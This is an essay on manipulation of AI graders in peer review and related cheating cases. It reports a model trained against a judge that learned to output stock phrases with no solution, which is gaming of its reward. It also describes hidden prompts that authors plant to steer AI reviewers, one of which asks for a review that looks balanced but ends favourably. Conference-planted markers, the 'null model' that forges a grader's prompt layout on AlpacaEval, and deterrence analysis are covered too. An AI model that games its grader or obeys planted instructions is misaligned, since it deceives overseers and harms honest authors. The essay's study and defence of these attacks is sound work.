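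To test this, the team added 100 marked AI reviews to the real ones. With the family-wise error rate limited to 0.1%, the citation method found 92 of them and flagged no honest review. With the shorter lists, the method found far fewer even at a 5% limit, catching 44% of the reviews with marked openings and 4% of those with marked technical terms.

### The markers at ICML 2026

In 2026, ICML had two policies on reviewers' use of language models. Policy A banned it, apart from incidental use in tools such as spelling checkers. Policy B let reviewers use the models to understand a paper and polish their writing, but not to judge the work. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that everyone under Policy A had either chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

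The organisers built a list of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. Every submitted PDF then carried a hidden instruction asking a model to include both in its review. The number of possible pairs is

170,000 × 169,999 / 2 = 14,449,915,000

so the chance of drawing any particular pair is about 1 in 14.4 billion. The chance of falsely flagging a reviewer is higher than that, because an honest review can contain several phrases from the list. A review with ten of them contains 45 pairs, which makes the chance of a match about 1 in 320 million. Over roughly 80,000 reviews, the chance of even one false flag would be about 1 in 4,000. With one phrase per paper instead of two, the same reviews would produce nearly five false flags on average.

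ICML later calculated the actual family-wise error rate for reviewers under Policy A as 1 in 10,000. This rate covers only chance matches. A reviewer who noticed the hidden instruction and quoted it in a complaint would also match, so a person checked every flagged review.

ICML found the markers in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers, and deleted those reviews. It also removed from the pool the 51 reviewers who had markers in more than half of their reviews, and deleted all their reviews. Many ICML papers have a designated *reciprocal reviewer*, who reviews other people's work in connection with that submission. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 had this role for papers still under consideration, and ICML rejected the 497 papers they represented, about 2% of all submissions.

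There is strong evidence that a model processed these papers and that its output reached the reviews. This evidence doesn't show how carefully the reviewers read the papers, and Agarwal and colleagues say they weren't judging the reviews' quality or the reviewers' intentions.

The 795 reviews are a minimum. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. If that held in practice, the markers missed up to one in five reviews copied straight from a chatbot, and probably many more that were rewritten. Reviewers could also find and remove the instruction, and the method was public for almost the entire review period. Agarwal and colleagues accept that the method may have caught only the most careless reviewers.

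Software that guesses from a text's style whether AI wrote it would have been much weaker evidence. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* reports that all five detectors tested classified some human-written reviews as AI-generated when a model had only polished them. ICLR used such detectors in 2026 to decide which reviews to look at, and left the judgement to the senior committee members in charge of the papers.

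ICML's markers show that a reviewer used a model, but not whether the paper influenced it, so they can't detect a manipulative author. They also depend on the same weakness that authors exploit with hidden prompts. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that NeurIPS planted similar instructions later in the year and that some reviewers complained.

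If developers train models to ignore hidden instructions, authors will find it harder to manipulate AI graders, but conferences will also lose this way of catching reviewers. For now, a conference that removes hidden text from submissions has to plant its own markers afterwards and keep a record of them, so that its staff don't mistake them for an attack by the author.

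## Investigating a flag and deciding the case

While reviewing for NeurIPS in 2026, Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, converted a paper from PDF to Word and saw hidden instructions to a language model. He assumed the authors had written them and rejected the paper. Then he found hidden instructions in a second paper, saw researchers discussing them on Reddit, and withdrew his objection. The Transmitter reports that the organisers had planted the text to catch reviewers who uploaded papers to chatbots, which NeurIPS bans as a breach of confidentiality.

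Auer thinks other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason. The organisers say they are telling reviewers who notice the text not to penalise the papers, but this doesn't help an author whose reviewer gives a low score and never mentions the text. Auer also objects to treating reviewers as suspects. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the conference's copy of her own paper. She thinks such measures put too much blame on reviewers. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's version, says researchers overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of reviewers pasting in AI-written reviews.

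Even if the markers are worth using, reviewers need a warning. NeurIPS could have told them that files might contain planted text, and asked them to report any hidden instruction instead of judging the authors for it. The organisers say that discussing the prompts in detail would make the prompts less effective, but ICML caught hundreds of reviewers with its markers even though the method was public.

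Hidden text is about as strong a flag as an evaluation can get, but Auer still blamed the wrong people. Before deciding a case, an institution has to find out where the suspicious material came from, whether it changed the score, and whether the submitter is responsible.

### Withdrawing a score without accusing anyone

Testing bodies separate the decision to invalidate a score from a finding of misconduct. Invalidating a score means withdrawing the result because it can't be trusted. A finding of misconduct means the person did something wrong, and it requires evidence about what they did and usually about what they knew.

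The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), a series of exams called Steps that doctors take to qualify for a licence, makes this separation explicit. Under the procedures that USMLE (2024) published for one group of examinees, a doubt about a score doesn't imply that the examinee broke the rules or knew of any breach. Anyone suspected of misconduct gets a separate notice under separate rules.

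An investigation of unusual results uncovered the group. In January 2024, USMLE announced that it had found a pattern of anomalous performance associated with Nepal. It said such patterns can indicate earlier access to secure exam content, and it invalidated the scores. In its FAQ, USMLE (2024) added that every flagged examinee had irregularities that would occur in fewer than 1 in 100 million cases under normal testing conditions.

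At that threshold, chance is not a serious explanation if the model of normal performance is sound, but a flagged candidate may still not have cheated knowingly. Suppose 30 candidates knowingly buy stolen questions, and ten others take a revision course whose teacher uses the same questions without saying where they came from. All 40 scores would be unreliable and the analysis could flag them all, but a quarter of the candidates wouldn't have knowingly cheated. Withdrawing the scores is therefore much easier to justify on statistics alone than accusing the candidates of cheating.

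Examinees had 15 days to ask for a retest or explain why their score was valid. A committee of staff from the exam's sponsoring organisations considered the explanations, and a second committee heard appeals. Neither allowed examinees to appear in person. The appeal committee would overturn a decision only if it was "clearly contrary to the weight of the evidence". It accepted no new supporting documents, so an appeal was a weak safeguard for someone who had failed to find the right document in the first 15 days.

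The retest was free, and it suits a licensing board, which needs to know whether a doctor is competent now. It is much weaker evidence about the original exam, because an honest candidate may have forgotten the material since then and a cheat may have learned it. An honest candidate whose ability is exactly at the pass mark will also fail the retest half the time.

Although nobody was accused of misconduct, the consequences of failing the retest were severe. Failing brought a three-year suspension, as did ignoring the notice, and a second failure after the suspension meant a permanent ban. Even a candidate who passed the retest would always have "Score Not Available" on her transcript for the first attempt, and an employer might well guess why. The first retests for the three Steps were in August, September and December 2024, so a doctor who had to repeat all three would have waited most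 of the year. An institution that invalidates scores without a finding of misconduct should keep the consequences as close as possible to those of having no score.

Two Nepali doctors, Latika Giri and Swechha Shrestha, sued the National Board of Medical Examiners, claiming that it had thrown out their scores because of their ethnicity and national origin. A federal judge, Christopher Cooper, dismissed the case on 27 January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nepali Test-Takers Fail in Bias Suit Against Medical Examiners* (2025). He ruled that they had waived their claims by signing release forms and had also failed to state a valid discrimination claim. The dismissal on these grounds doesn't show whether the statistical flags were right.

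### English tests and British visas

The British government went much further based on forensic evidence. In February 2014 the BBC programme *Panorama* showed stand-ins taking the speaking part of the TOEIC, an English test used for visa applications, and invigilators reading out answers to the multiple-choice parts. The test was run by a subsidiary of ETS, which also runs the GRE. ETS used voice-recognition software to look for the same voice under several names, and two listeners independently checked each match. It then reclassified some results to fit the pattern at the centre where the tests were taken.

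The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019) gives the results for tests taken in the UK between 2011 and 2014.

| ETS's verdict | Tests | Share | What the Home Office did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid: clear evidence of a stand-in | 33,663 | 58% | Revoked the visa if it could identify the person |
| Questionable: less conclusive evidence | 22,476 | 39% | Required a new test and an interview before extending the visa |
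| Released: accepted as valid | 2,222 | 4% | Nothing |

There was good evidence of cheating on a huge scale. Speaking scores were at a fluent level in 92% of the invalid tests, compared with 28% of the tests that ETS cleared. One would expect this difference if fluent stand-ins had taken the invalid tests. By 2019 courts had convicted 25 people involved in organising the fraud.

It was much less clear how many of the individual flags were wrong. ETS had never used voice recognition on this test, and it ran no pilot or control group. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, sent five officials, none of them an expert, to see the process. It revoked visas for two years before commissioning an expert opinion. An expert for the National Union of Students suggested there might be as many as 2,000 errors. The Home Office's own expert put the error rate well below 1%. He started from a 2% error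 rate in a pilot on a different ETS exam and reasoned that the listeners, who had rejected 42% of the software's matches, would have removed most of the mistakes.

That reasoning depends on how good the listeners were, which neither expert knew. If 2% of the matches were wrong and the listeners had rejected matches at random, 2% of the remaining ones would still be wrong, affecting about 670 people. The National Audit Office also found 100 supposedly invalid speaking tests with scores below the level required for study. A professional stand-in should have done better, but the Home Office hadn't investigated these cases.

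By March 2019 about 2,500 people with a flagged test had been forcibly removed from the UK, and 7,200 had left voluntarily, though not always because of the test. Tribunals had heard about 12,500 appeals, and individuals won roughly 40% of those that ended in a win for either side. Many succeeded on human rights grounds such as family life, so the 40% isn't the share of flags that were wrong. The Home Office analysed only its first 385 defeats. In 17% of those cases the person had proved their innocence, and in another 57% the tribunal found cheating unproven.

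Judges gradually became more confident in the evidence. In 2016 the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, held in *SM and Qadir* that the government had met its *evidential burden*, meaning it had produced enough evidence to require an answer. But the evidence had "multiple frailties", and after hearing the two appellants' side, the tribunal found that the government hadn't met its *legal burden* of proving them dishonest. In *DK and RK* (2022), the tribunal considered the evidence "amply sufficient" to require a response. It also stressed that the burden of proof never moves to the accused, so the government still has to show that a flagged person was more likely than not dishonest.

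The Upper Tribunal's *Varkey & Joseph* (2024) shows that answering a flag takes more than a possible innocent explanation. Mr Varkey had a degree in English literature and had reached the required speaking standard every time he took a rival test, although he had repeatedly failed its reading section. His lawyers said a test centre could seat honest candidates in one room and upload stand-ins' tests from another without the candidates knowing. The tribunal accepted that this could happen, but said that to say "something is possible is not to say it is probable". It found that he had cheated, as the Home Office's *Educational Testing Service (ETS)* (2026) guidance records.

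These later rulings make it likely that most of the flags were right, but they don't excuse how the Home Office acted in 2014. At the time, it didn't know how reliable the evidence was, and some people could appeal only after leaving the country. In December 2017 the courts ruled that such appeals were inadequate, because a fair hearing had to include oral testimony. *Preparing and Presenting ETS Applications* (Lewis, 2018) quotes a 2017 judgment in which the Court of Appeal observed that mass cheating at a test centre doesn't make everyone who sat the test there guilty.

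People who had cleared their names could still face the same accusation in later court cases. In *Hossain & Ors v The Home Office*, a claim for damages, Williams (2026) had to decide whether the government could keep certain passages in its defence. According to Blackstone Chambers, whose barristers acted for the claimants, she ruled in June 2026 that the Home Office couldn't again accuse two people whom a tribunal had found not to have cheated. The accusation against a third claimant, whose appeal had never been decided, stayed in the defence. Solicitors Journal's *High Court strips fraud insinuations from Home Office defences* reports that she later struck out many more passages.

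Another man applied for permanent residence after a tribunal found the alleged deception unproved, but the Home Office refused him. The Upper Tribunal ruled in his favour in October 2025, and the government took the case to the Court of Appeal, which listed it for July 2026, according to Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The King on the Application of Md Shahadat Hossain* (2026). An institution that clears someone should also reverse the consequences of the accusation, including by withdrawing any warning it sent to other institutions.

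### From flag to decision with an AI grader

An investigator of a suspect submission has one large advantage over ETS, because whatever might have misled the grader is usually still in the file. The operator should therefore save the upload exactly as it arrived, with a hash and the time, along with the extracted text, the grader's version and instructions, and every score. Checking only the journal version would have missed the hidden text that Nick Brown found in a preprint. At NeurIPS, the authors' original upload would have shown that they hadn't written the planted text.

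Poor records caused much of the trouble in the British cases. The audio files had lost their time, date and location stamps. Some students who obtained their recordings heard someone else's voice, which could mean that a stand-in took the test or that ETS had attached the wrong file to their name. One student said the Home Office's letter gave Leicester as his test location, but that he had taken the test in London and had bank records showing he was there that day.

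The investigator next tries to reproduce the effect by having the same version of the grader score the file several times as submitted and several times without the suspect passage. If the second set of scores is lower by more than the normal noise, the passage raised the score. The second set also gives a direct estimate of what the honest score would have been, which no exam board has. The institution can use that estimate or a human grader's score, and may not need a retest. If the doubt is about who wrote the work, regrading can't settle it, and a student would have to answer a new question under supervision.

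Reproducing the effect doesn't prove intent, so the investigator has to look for innocent explanations. The passage might be an example in a paper about prompt injection, a leftover from a template, or the work of a co-author or editing agency. Edit histories and earlier drafts can often show which explanation is right. As in Mr Varkey's case, a theory about what could have happened should count for little without evidence that it did.

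The submitter then needs to see the evidence, including the passage, where it appears in the file and both sets of scores. Fifteen days is short for someone who has to trace an old draft. If the result could be a ban, the submitter should be able to speak at the hearing, at least by video, because deciding whether someone was dishonest often depends on whether their account remains credible under questioning.

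The institution should publish its standard of proof before any case arises. USMLE withdraws a score when it has a "good faith basis" for doubting the score. This is a low standard, but it is workable if the person can easily get another score. A finding of misconduct should require at least that guilt is "more likely than not". A serious penalty calls for stronger evidence, because if an institution penalised 100 people who were each 60% likely to be guilty, about 40 of them would be innocent.

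Keeping the two decisions apart gives four possible outcomes for suspicious text.

| Did the text raise the score? | Did the submitter knowingly put it there? | Score | Submitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Replace | Finding of misconduct |
| Yes | Not proved | Replace | No finding |
| No | Yes | Keep | Finding of attempted manipulation |
| No | Not proved | Keep | No finding |

An appeal should consider new evidence as well as how the first decision was made. USMLE's examinees can't present new evidence on appeal, but a submitter who finds the old template a month later should be able to show it to the appeal panel.

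A large gap between machine and human scores corresponds to ETS's questionable category, and on its own it justifies changing only the score. Even text shared by dozens of unrelated submissions may come from a template that most of the submitters used without checking it.

### The trap defence

Some researchers whose preprints contained hidden prompts said they had meant to trap reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. This could be true, since ICML and NeurIPS set such traps themselves.

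Lin rejects the defence because the instructions consistently served the authors' own interests. This is a good argument, because a trap has to produce something that an honest reviewer wouldn't write. ICML's markers were instructions to include two randomly chosen phrases, with no request for a particular verdict. A request for praise benefits the author but exposes nobody, because an honest reviewer might also write a favourable review. The instruction that Brown found, quoted by Retraction Watch, is even harder to defend as a trap. It was to write a review that seemed balanced but ended favourably, which would help to conceal the reviewer's use of AI.

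The same test would have helped Auer. The planted NeurIPS text was an instruction to use stock phrases, which gave the authors no advantage, so there was reason to suspect that someone else had put it there.

Lin's argument shows what the text was for, but not which of several authors added it. An author could have wanted both to catch a lazy reviewer and to gain from it, though the second motive is enough for misconduct. Neutral wording would make the defence believable, especially if the author had told an editor about the trap before submitting. Even so, a conference can reasonably forbid private traps, because reviewers and editors can't tell them from attacks and an author has no authority to test reviewers.

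### Where editing ends

An investigator can prove a case about a hidden instruction from the file, because the file contains text that a human reader can't see and that tells a model what to conclude. Rewording doesn't prove manipulation in this way, because any helpful colleague might have suggested the same change. In Yang and colleagues' example, the change that impressed the grader was calling a paper's two datasets complementary.

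There is still a serious case for punishing repeated rewording. It can raise a score by more than a point, and when a conference has limited places, a paper that gets in this way pushes out a better one. An author who tests hundreds of versions on a model knows that the research hasn't improved. If only hidden instructions are an offence, clumsy manipulators get caught while those with more skill and money don't. And sometimes intent can be proved, for example by a message between co-authors or a log of hundreds of trial gradings.

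But most cases would have no such log, and the text alone can't supply the missing evidence. Using the figures from the earlier example, if half of all authors had tuned their papers, more than a third of those flagged by a one-point gap between the machine and human scores would be honest. People writing in a second language would probably be at particular risk of being wrongly flagged, since they have the most reason to let a model rework their prose. Authors have also always written with reviewers in mind, and ICML now offers them AI feedback on drafts. If a rule forbade tailoring papers to reviewers too well, authors would have no way of knowing how much was allowed.

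The argument about harm is right, but it supports correcting the score more than punishing the author. An institution can still forbid and penalise particular acts that leave evidence, such as opening extra accounts to get around a limit on trial gradings, or claiming in the new abstract to have shown something the experiments didn't show. These rules don't cover someone who practises at home on a rented model and makes no false claims. If her paper's score looks inflated, human experts can regrade it and replace the score with their own, without deciding why she chose her words.

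## Deterring manipulation

If an institution only regrades a paper it suspects of manipulation, the author loses whatever she gained but ends up no worse off than if she had been honest, so she may as well try. A penalty makes trying riskier, provided she thinks the institution might catch her.

### When manipulation pays

Let *p* be the chance that a manipulation works, *G* the gain if it does, *d* the chance that the institution catches the submitter, and *L* what she loses if it does. Manipulation pays when

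*p* × *G* > *d* × *L*

Suppose manipulation works 57% of the time, about the average that Li, Filippov and colleagues measured for text added to exam answers, and the penalty is three times as large as the gain from success. Manipulation is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught exceeds 0.57/3, or 19%. If an audit detects 90% of manipulated work, the institution has to audit about 21% of submissions (0.19/0.90), chosen at random.

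The table shows how that share changes with the penalty and with how well the grader is protected. The 44% figure is roughly the average success rate after the same researchers added warnings to the grader's instructions. The 15% figure is the success rate of forged examples against GPT-5 mini with a guard model.

| Penalty as a multiple of the gain | Audits needed if 57% of attempts work | If 44% work | If 15% work |
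|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Impossible | 98% | 33% |
| 1 | 63% | 49% | 17% |
| 3 | 21% | 16% | 6% |
| 10 | 6% | 5% | 2% |

Cutting the success rate from 57% to 15% saves as many audits as making the penalty almost four times as heavy, and it does not increase the harm to people whom an audit wrongly accuses.

The institution should punish failed attempts as well as successful ones. If it punished only attempts that raised the score, a submitter would face no penalty when her attempt failed, and the required audit rate would rise from 21% to 37%. If the institution punishes all attempts and also cancels the gain when it catches her, the required rate falls slightly, from 21% to 18%.

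Some checks are fast enough to run on every paper. Murray's comparison of a file with its visible pages took about 68 seconds per paper, so one laptop could check 10,000 papers in about eight days. If that check caught 90% of manipulated files, a penalty just under two-thirds the size of the gain would be enough to deter hidden text.

### Cameras and threats in Romania

Some of the best evidence on detection and punishment comes from the Romanian baccalaureate, the school-leaving exam that largely decides who gets into university. By 2010, cheating was routine. Students pooled money before the exam to pay supervisors to look away or help with the answers. Richer students could also pay an examiner privately to raise a mark or swap an exam paper. In one school that year, police found 56 envelopes containing money and students' names.

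In 2011 the government threatened corrupt teachers with dismissal and prison, and barred students caught cheating from retaking the exam for at least a year. The threats were believable because many teachers were already on trial over the 2010 exam. A month before the 2011 exam, the education ministry also urged counties to install cameras in exam centres. Of the 42 counties, 25 did so, and the rest blamed a lack of funds. Cameras became compulsory in 2012.

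*Fighting Corruption in Education* (Borcan, Lindahl and Mitrut, 2017) compared score changes in the two groups of counties, using results for 731,505 students from 2009 to 2012. Every county faced the new penalties, so any extra fall in scores in counties with cameras measures the cameras' additional effect.

Cameras lowered scores on the written Romanian exam, which every student takes, by 0.35 points out of ten and cut the chance of passing the whole baccalaureate by 9.5 percentage points. The oral Romanian exam covers the same material but no longer counts towards the result, so students had little reason to pay bribes for it. Oral scores did not fall comparably, so weaker students or worse teaching are unlikely to explain the drop in written scores.

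The counties chose whether to install cameras, and those that did had fewer poor students, so this wasn't a true experiment. Borcan and colleagues adjusted for poverty and for each county's earlier trend. They can't completely rule out that the cameras made students nervous.

The fall in the national pass rate, from 81.3% in 2009 to 48.2% in 2011, exaggerates the effect of the campaign. Part of the fall came in 2010, when the ministry made the exam harder to pass. The ministry stopped counting the oral exam and removed an optional test for which about three-quarters of students had chosen physical education, usually with full marks.

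### Who lost out

Borcan and colleagues expected cleaner exams to help poor students, who could least afford bribes. Instead, the cameras lowered poor students' results much more.

| Effect of cameras | Poor students | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing | −14.3 percentage points | −8.1 percentage points |
| Overall score, out of ten | −0.78 | −0.43 |

The gap was almost as large among students with similar middle school marks. At one elite university, the cameras reduced poor students' share of admissions by an estimated 2.4 percentage points.

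The most likely explanation is that the pooled bribes had worked like a public good. Once some students had paid a supervisor to look away, everyone in the room could copy, including those who hadn't paid. The cameras stopped the copying but couldn't record a private payment to an examiner. Cheating had also hidden how far behind many poor students were. The researchers recommend keeping the anti-corruption measures while investigating why poor students do worse.

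### Certainty and severity

In the deterrence condition, doubling the chance of being caught has the same effect as doubling the penalty. The evidence from Romania and Moldova does not fully establish whether people actually respond equally to both.

Moldova copied the Romanian campaign in stages. In 2012 it made students sign a statement that they had no phones or other cheating aids, and threatened to ban anyone caught with one for at least a year. The pass rate fell from above 90% to 88.3%. In 2013 it put cameras in every exam centre, and the pass rate fell to 68.3%. This suggests that detection matters far more than threats, but Borcan and colleagues point out that Moldova's threats were less credible than Romania's, which followed a wave of trials.

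In Romania, scores also fell sharply in counties without cameras. The cameras account for only 30% to 40% of the total fall in written Romanian, and the threats probably explain much of the rest. The evidence on the threats is weaker because the whole country faced them at once. It also doesn't separate the severity of punishment from its certainty, since the trials gave everyone reason to think the authorities would catch more people. Neither country changed the size of the penalty while keeping the chance of being caught the same, as a proper comparison would require.

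Evidence suggests that monitoring and penalties each need the other to deter misconduct. In research that Borcan and colleagues summarise, monitoring Indian nurses' attendance didn't get them to come to work when there was no credible threat to their pay or jobs. In a field experiment, employees shirked more when they could see that their employer was checking less often.

Practical considerations also favour frequent detection and moderate penalties. Organisers hesitate to impose harsh penalties, as ICML did in 2025 when it let papers with hidden prompts stand. If submitters expect an institution to impose a penalty of three times the gain from manipulation on only a third of the people it catches, the expected penalty is no larger than the gain, and the required audit rate rises from 21% to 63%.

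Severe penalties also concentrate the harm from mistakes. Suppose 1 in 1,000 audits of honest work ends in a wrongful penalty, and there are 10,000 honest submissions. With a threefold penalty and 21% audits, about two innocent people are penalized on average. With a tenfold penalty and 6% audits, the average is 0.6. The total harm is about the same, but each person wrongly penalized bears far more of it under the tenfold penalty. A tenfold penalty should also require stronger proof, so the institution would convict fewer of the guilty and would need more audits than the table shows.

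### Pledges and warnings

Universities often ask students to sign an honour code, which might work by appealing to their conscience or by reminding them of the rule and the penalty. We can't separate these effects in Moldova, because the signed statement was introduced together with the threat of a ban. The whole country used the statement, so we also can't rule out other causes for the small fall in the pass rate that year.

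Comparisons of universities with and without honour codes can overstate how much the codes reduce cheating. A university where few people cheat may find it easier to adopt a code, so the code may get credit for honesty that was already there. If researchers rely on surveys, students who have signed a code may also be less willing to admit to cheating.

An explicit promise doesn't deter everyone. In 2026, ICML used planted markers to catch 506 reviewers who had used language models after agreeing not to. Nobody knows how many more would have used one if they hadn't promised.

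Breaking the rules was also a very bad bet for these reviewers. ICML's *LLM Policy* had warned that it could lead to desk rejection, which means rejecting a paper without completing its review. Suppose a chatbot saves a reviewer five hours, and losing a place at the conference is as bad for her as losing 100 hours of work. A 5% chance of being caught would cancel the benefit, and the real chance was probably far higher for anyone who copied a chatbot's review. Many reviewers had probably never heard of the markers or didn't think the markers would catch them, and a heavier penalty would have done little to change that.

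A penalty can't deter people who don't know they are committing an offence. Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) describes an author who got the idea of a hidden prompt from a social media post. The conference's rules didn't explicitly forbid it, and the author learned only when the paper was rejected that it counted as scientific misconduct. Conferences have since written clearer rules, but authors may still miss them. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, which applies to its 2027 conference, explains at length what authors must disclose but doesn't mention hidden prompts. ICLR does require authors to read and acknowledge its general Code of Ethics.

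A conference could test a warning by showing a randomly chosen half of its authors a prominent notice on the submission page stating the audit rate and penalty. The same rules would apply to everyone, and the conference would check every file for hidden text. If 1% of authors normally hide instructions, detecting a fall to 0.5% would take about 4,700 submissions in each group, which a large conference could manage. If the normal rate is 0.1%, detecting a fall to 0.05% would take about 47,000 in each group, more than twice ICLR's total for 2026.

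### Penalties at AI conferences

Three large AI conferences now have explicit penalties for hidden prompts. ICML can reject every submission by an author who tries prompt injection. ICLR treats a hidden prompt as attempted collusion, because the author is asking for a favourable review. If the prompt works, ICLR also holds the reviewer responsible for passing on the model's verdict. The Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) uses much the same reasoning. It rejects the paper without review and may impose further sanctions.

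| Conference in 2026 | Penalty for the author | Penalty for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| ICML | Possible rejection of all the author's submissions | Possible rejection of the reviewer's own papers for breaking the rules on AI use |
| ICLR | Possible rejection of one or more submissions | Shared responsibility if a hidden prompt produces a favourable review |
| CVPR | Rejection of the paper and possibly further sanctions | Possible rejection of the reviewer's own papers if a hidden prompt sways an AI-assisted review |

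Rejecting only the manipulated paper is a weak deterrent, because the author of a bad paper has little to lose. Suppose a paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, and a hidden prompt works 57% of the time, raising that chance to 40% when it does. If nobody notices the prompt, the paper's overall chance is 27%. The conference would have to catch 63% of such attempts to make honesty the better choice.

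ICML's rule makes a big difference to an author with other papers at stake. If she has three more submissions, each with a 25% chance of acceptance, the conference has to catch only 17% of attempts to deter her. But the rule adds no deterrent for a student with a single submission. Barring offenders from the following year's conference, much as Romania barred students from retakes, would give that student something to lose. The rule also puts co-authors' papers at risk. The author in the APA's account hadn't consulted the co-authors before adding the prompt, though they didn't object afterwards.

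Authors cannot easily judge their chance of being caught. ICLR (2026) reports desk-rejecting 779 of its 19,525 submissions for breaking rules on procedure or content, but gives no separate figure for hidden prompts. Publishing that figure each year, along with the share of files checked, would make the threat more credible without telling anyone how to avoid detection.

### Rejecting a reviewer's own paper

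ICML rejected 497 papers in 2026 to punish reviewers who had broken its rules on AI use, not authors who had manipulated AI reviewers. ICLR and CVPR also threaten to reject the papers of irresponsible reviewers, but few institutions reject research on such a scale to punish misconduct in reviewing.

The penalty could still reduce manipulation indirectly. A hidden prompt does nothing if the reviewer reads the paper herself, so every reviewer who stops pasting papers into a chatbot lowers *p* for authors. The penalty also gives reviewers a reason to check any AI output they are allowed to use.

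However, rejecting a paper because its author reviewed badly can exclude excellent work from the conference, and it penalises the co-authors too. The penalty also depends on circumstances unrelated to the offence. As Agarwal and colleagues explain, 108 of the 506 reviewers weren't the designated reviewers for any paper still under consideration, so they lost no paper for the same conduct. Suspending people from reviewing and submitting for a fixed period would treat them more equally.

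No study has yet shown that any of these penalties reduced manipulation. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 230 publications and institutional records and found much better evidence that AI policies have spread than that they work. One comparison it cites found that AI-assisted writing grew about as fast in journals with AI policies as in those without, but the comparison lacked the dates the journals adopted their policies. It also measured AI use, which many policies allow, so it is weak evidence about manipulation. Counting the authors caught each year wouldn't show whether penalties work either, because a rising count could mean more cheating or better detection.

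### Whether cheating stops or moves

A fall in one kind of cheating, or at one school, can hide a rise elsewhere. In Romania, teachers who could no longer sell help in the exam room might have sold more private favours. Borcan and colleagues couldn't rule this out, although they think the end of shared cheating explains most of what happened to poor students. In Atlanta, suspicious answers fell at Cook Elementary after monitors arrived but rose at the unmonitored school its principal had moved to.

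People who can't influence an AI reviewer may try to influence human reviewers instead. During ICLR's 2026 reviews, someone exploited a flaw in the submission system and released the names of many authors and reviewers. ICLR immediately received reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment, and reviewers felt pressured to change their scores. The organisers restored all scores to their pre-discussion values and assigned new senior reviewers. Penalties for hidden prompts didn't cause this, but it shows how quickly some people will try to influence reviewers once they can identify them.

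With AI graders, the most obvious alternative to injecting instructions is to revise a paper's presentation repeatedly until it scores better. In earlier experiments, injection raised an unprotected reviewer's scores by about 3 points out of ten, and repeated revision raised them by about 1.2. If an audit deterred every injection but all those authors switched to revision, it would remove only about 1.8 of the 3 points. Anyone can paste in a hidden prompt from social media, while repeated revision takes some skill and money. Penalties might therefore leave better-resourced authors with an advantage, much as Romania's cameras left private bribes unaffected.

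Operators can use a second grader, hidden from authors, to help detect whether manipulation has changed form. Suppose hidden prompts become rarer after an operator introduces a penalty, but the gap between the two graders' scores grows. If neither grader has changed, authors have probably switched to rewording their text.

### When there is no offence to punish

Investigators must be able to recognise an offence before it can be punished. In 2026 ICLR looked for invented references, which suit this requirement because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. Even so, ICLR found that its software often made mistakes, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. At least three people checked each paper with a flagged reference, and authors could appeal.

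A cleverly reworded abstract contains nothing comparable to check. The chance of proving misconduct is close to zero, so a larger penalty achieves very little. The only other possible deterrent is the cost of the rewording, which can be as low as $1 for an abstract.

Random regrading doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an author would pay $100 for a higher score, rewording the paper raises its score 38% of the time, and experts replace the scores of a random share of papers. Without a penalty, the experts would have to regrade more than 97% of papers to bring the author's expected gain below $1.

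The experts can do much better by concentrating on papers near the acceptance line. If rewording never adds more than 1.5 points, they need to regrade only the papers that score up to 1.5 points above the line, and use their own scores to decide which to accept. A paper that scores higher would have passed without the rewording, and one that remains below the line has gained nothing from it. The experts should also regrade papers just below the line to correct errors that hurt honest authors.

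Rewording could still send a weak paper to an expert who happens to be lenient, so each of these papers needs to be graded by more than one expert. The method also works only when the result is a pass or a fail. If every extra mark matters, as in a ranking for scholarships, there is no single cutoff to protect, and the operator has to give the machine score less weight for everyone.

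## When the submitter is an AI model

Penalties and warnings are meant for people who can consider what they might lose. But AI graders also score the work of other AI models, and a model can manipulate its grader without anyone deciding that it should.

Developers submit models to AI graders for leaderboard rankings and for training. On a leaderboard, a grader judges many models' answers to a fixed set of questions, because collecting enough human votes on a new model takes weeks or months. A high rank is good publicity, so the developer has much the same motive as an author who wants a paper accepted. In training, the grader scores a model's practice answers, and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score acts as a reward, so training reinforces whatever raises it, including answers the grader overrates by mistake.

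### A constant answer on a leaderboard

AlpacaEval 2.0 is a benchmark of 805 instructions. In 2024 its grader, a version of GPT-4, compared each model's answers with reference answers and picked the better one. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues tested a "null model", a program that ignores the question and always returns the same text. Its win rate was 86.5% after the benchmark's adjustment for length, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time.

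Text that praised itself or asked to win had a win rate below 1%. The successful text copied the layout of the grader's prompt, so the grader mistook a forged comparison for the real one. This alone achieved a 76.8% win rate, and an automated search for a better opening raised it further. The researchers tuned the text on a public set of instructions and never used the benchmark's own, so keeping the benchmark's instructions private would not have stopped them. The method also matched or beat the best models on two other benchmarks.

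Without the length adjustment, the null model's win rate was 76.9%. The adjustment is meant to stop models from winning by being wordy, but it raised the null model's win rate by almost ten points because its empty answer was short.

Anyone who had compared the null model's answers with one another would have caught the cheating at once, although Zheng and colleagues warn that a determined cheat could use a language model to write subtler text. The grader is also long out of date, but the experiment still shows that a grader can agree well with people on ordinary answers and fail completely on an answer that no ordinary model would give.

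### When the score is a reward

Unlike the null model, which was a deliberate attack, the similar failure in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) was found by accident. The researchers were training a model to solve problems, using Qwen2.5-72B to judge each answer against a reference solution. The answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, until the model was writing only stock phrases that introduce a solution, with no solution after them, and the judge kept marking them correct.

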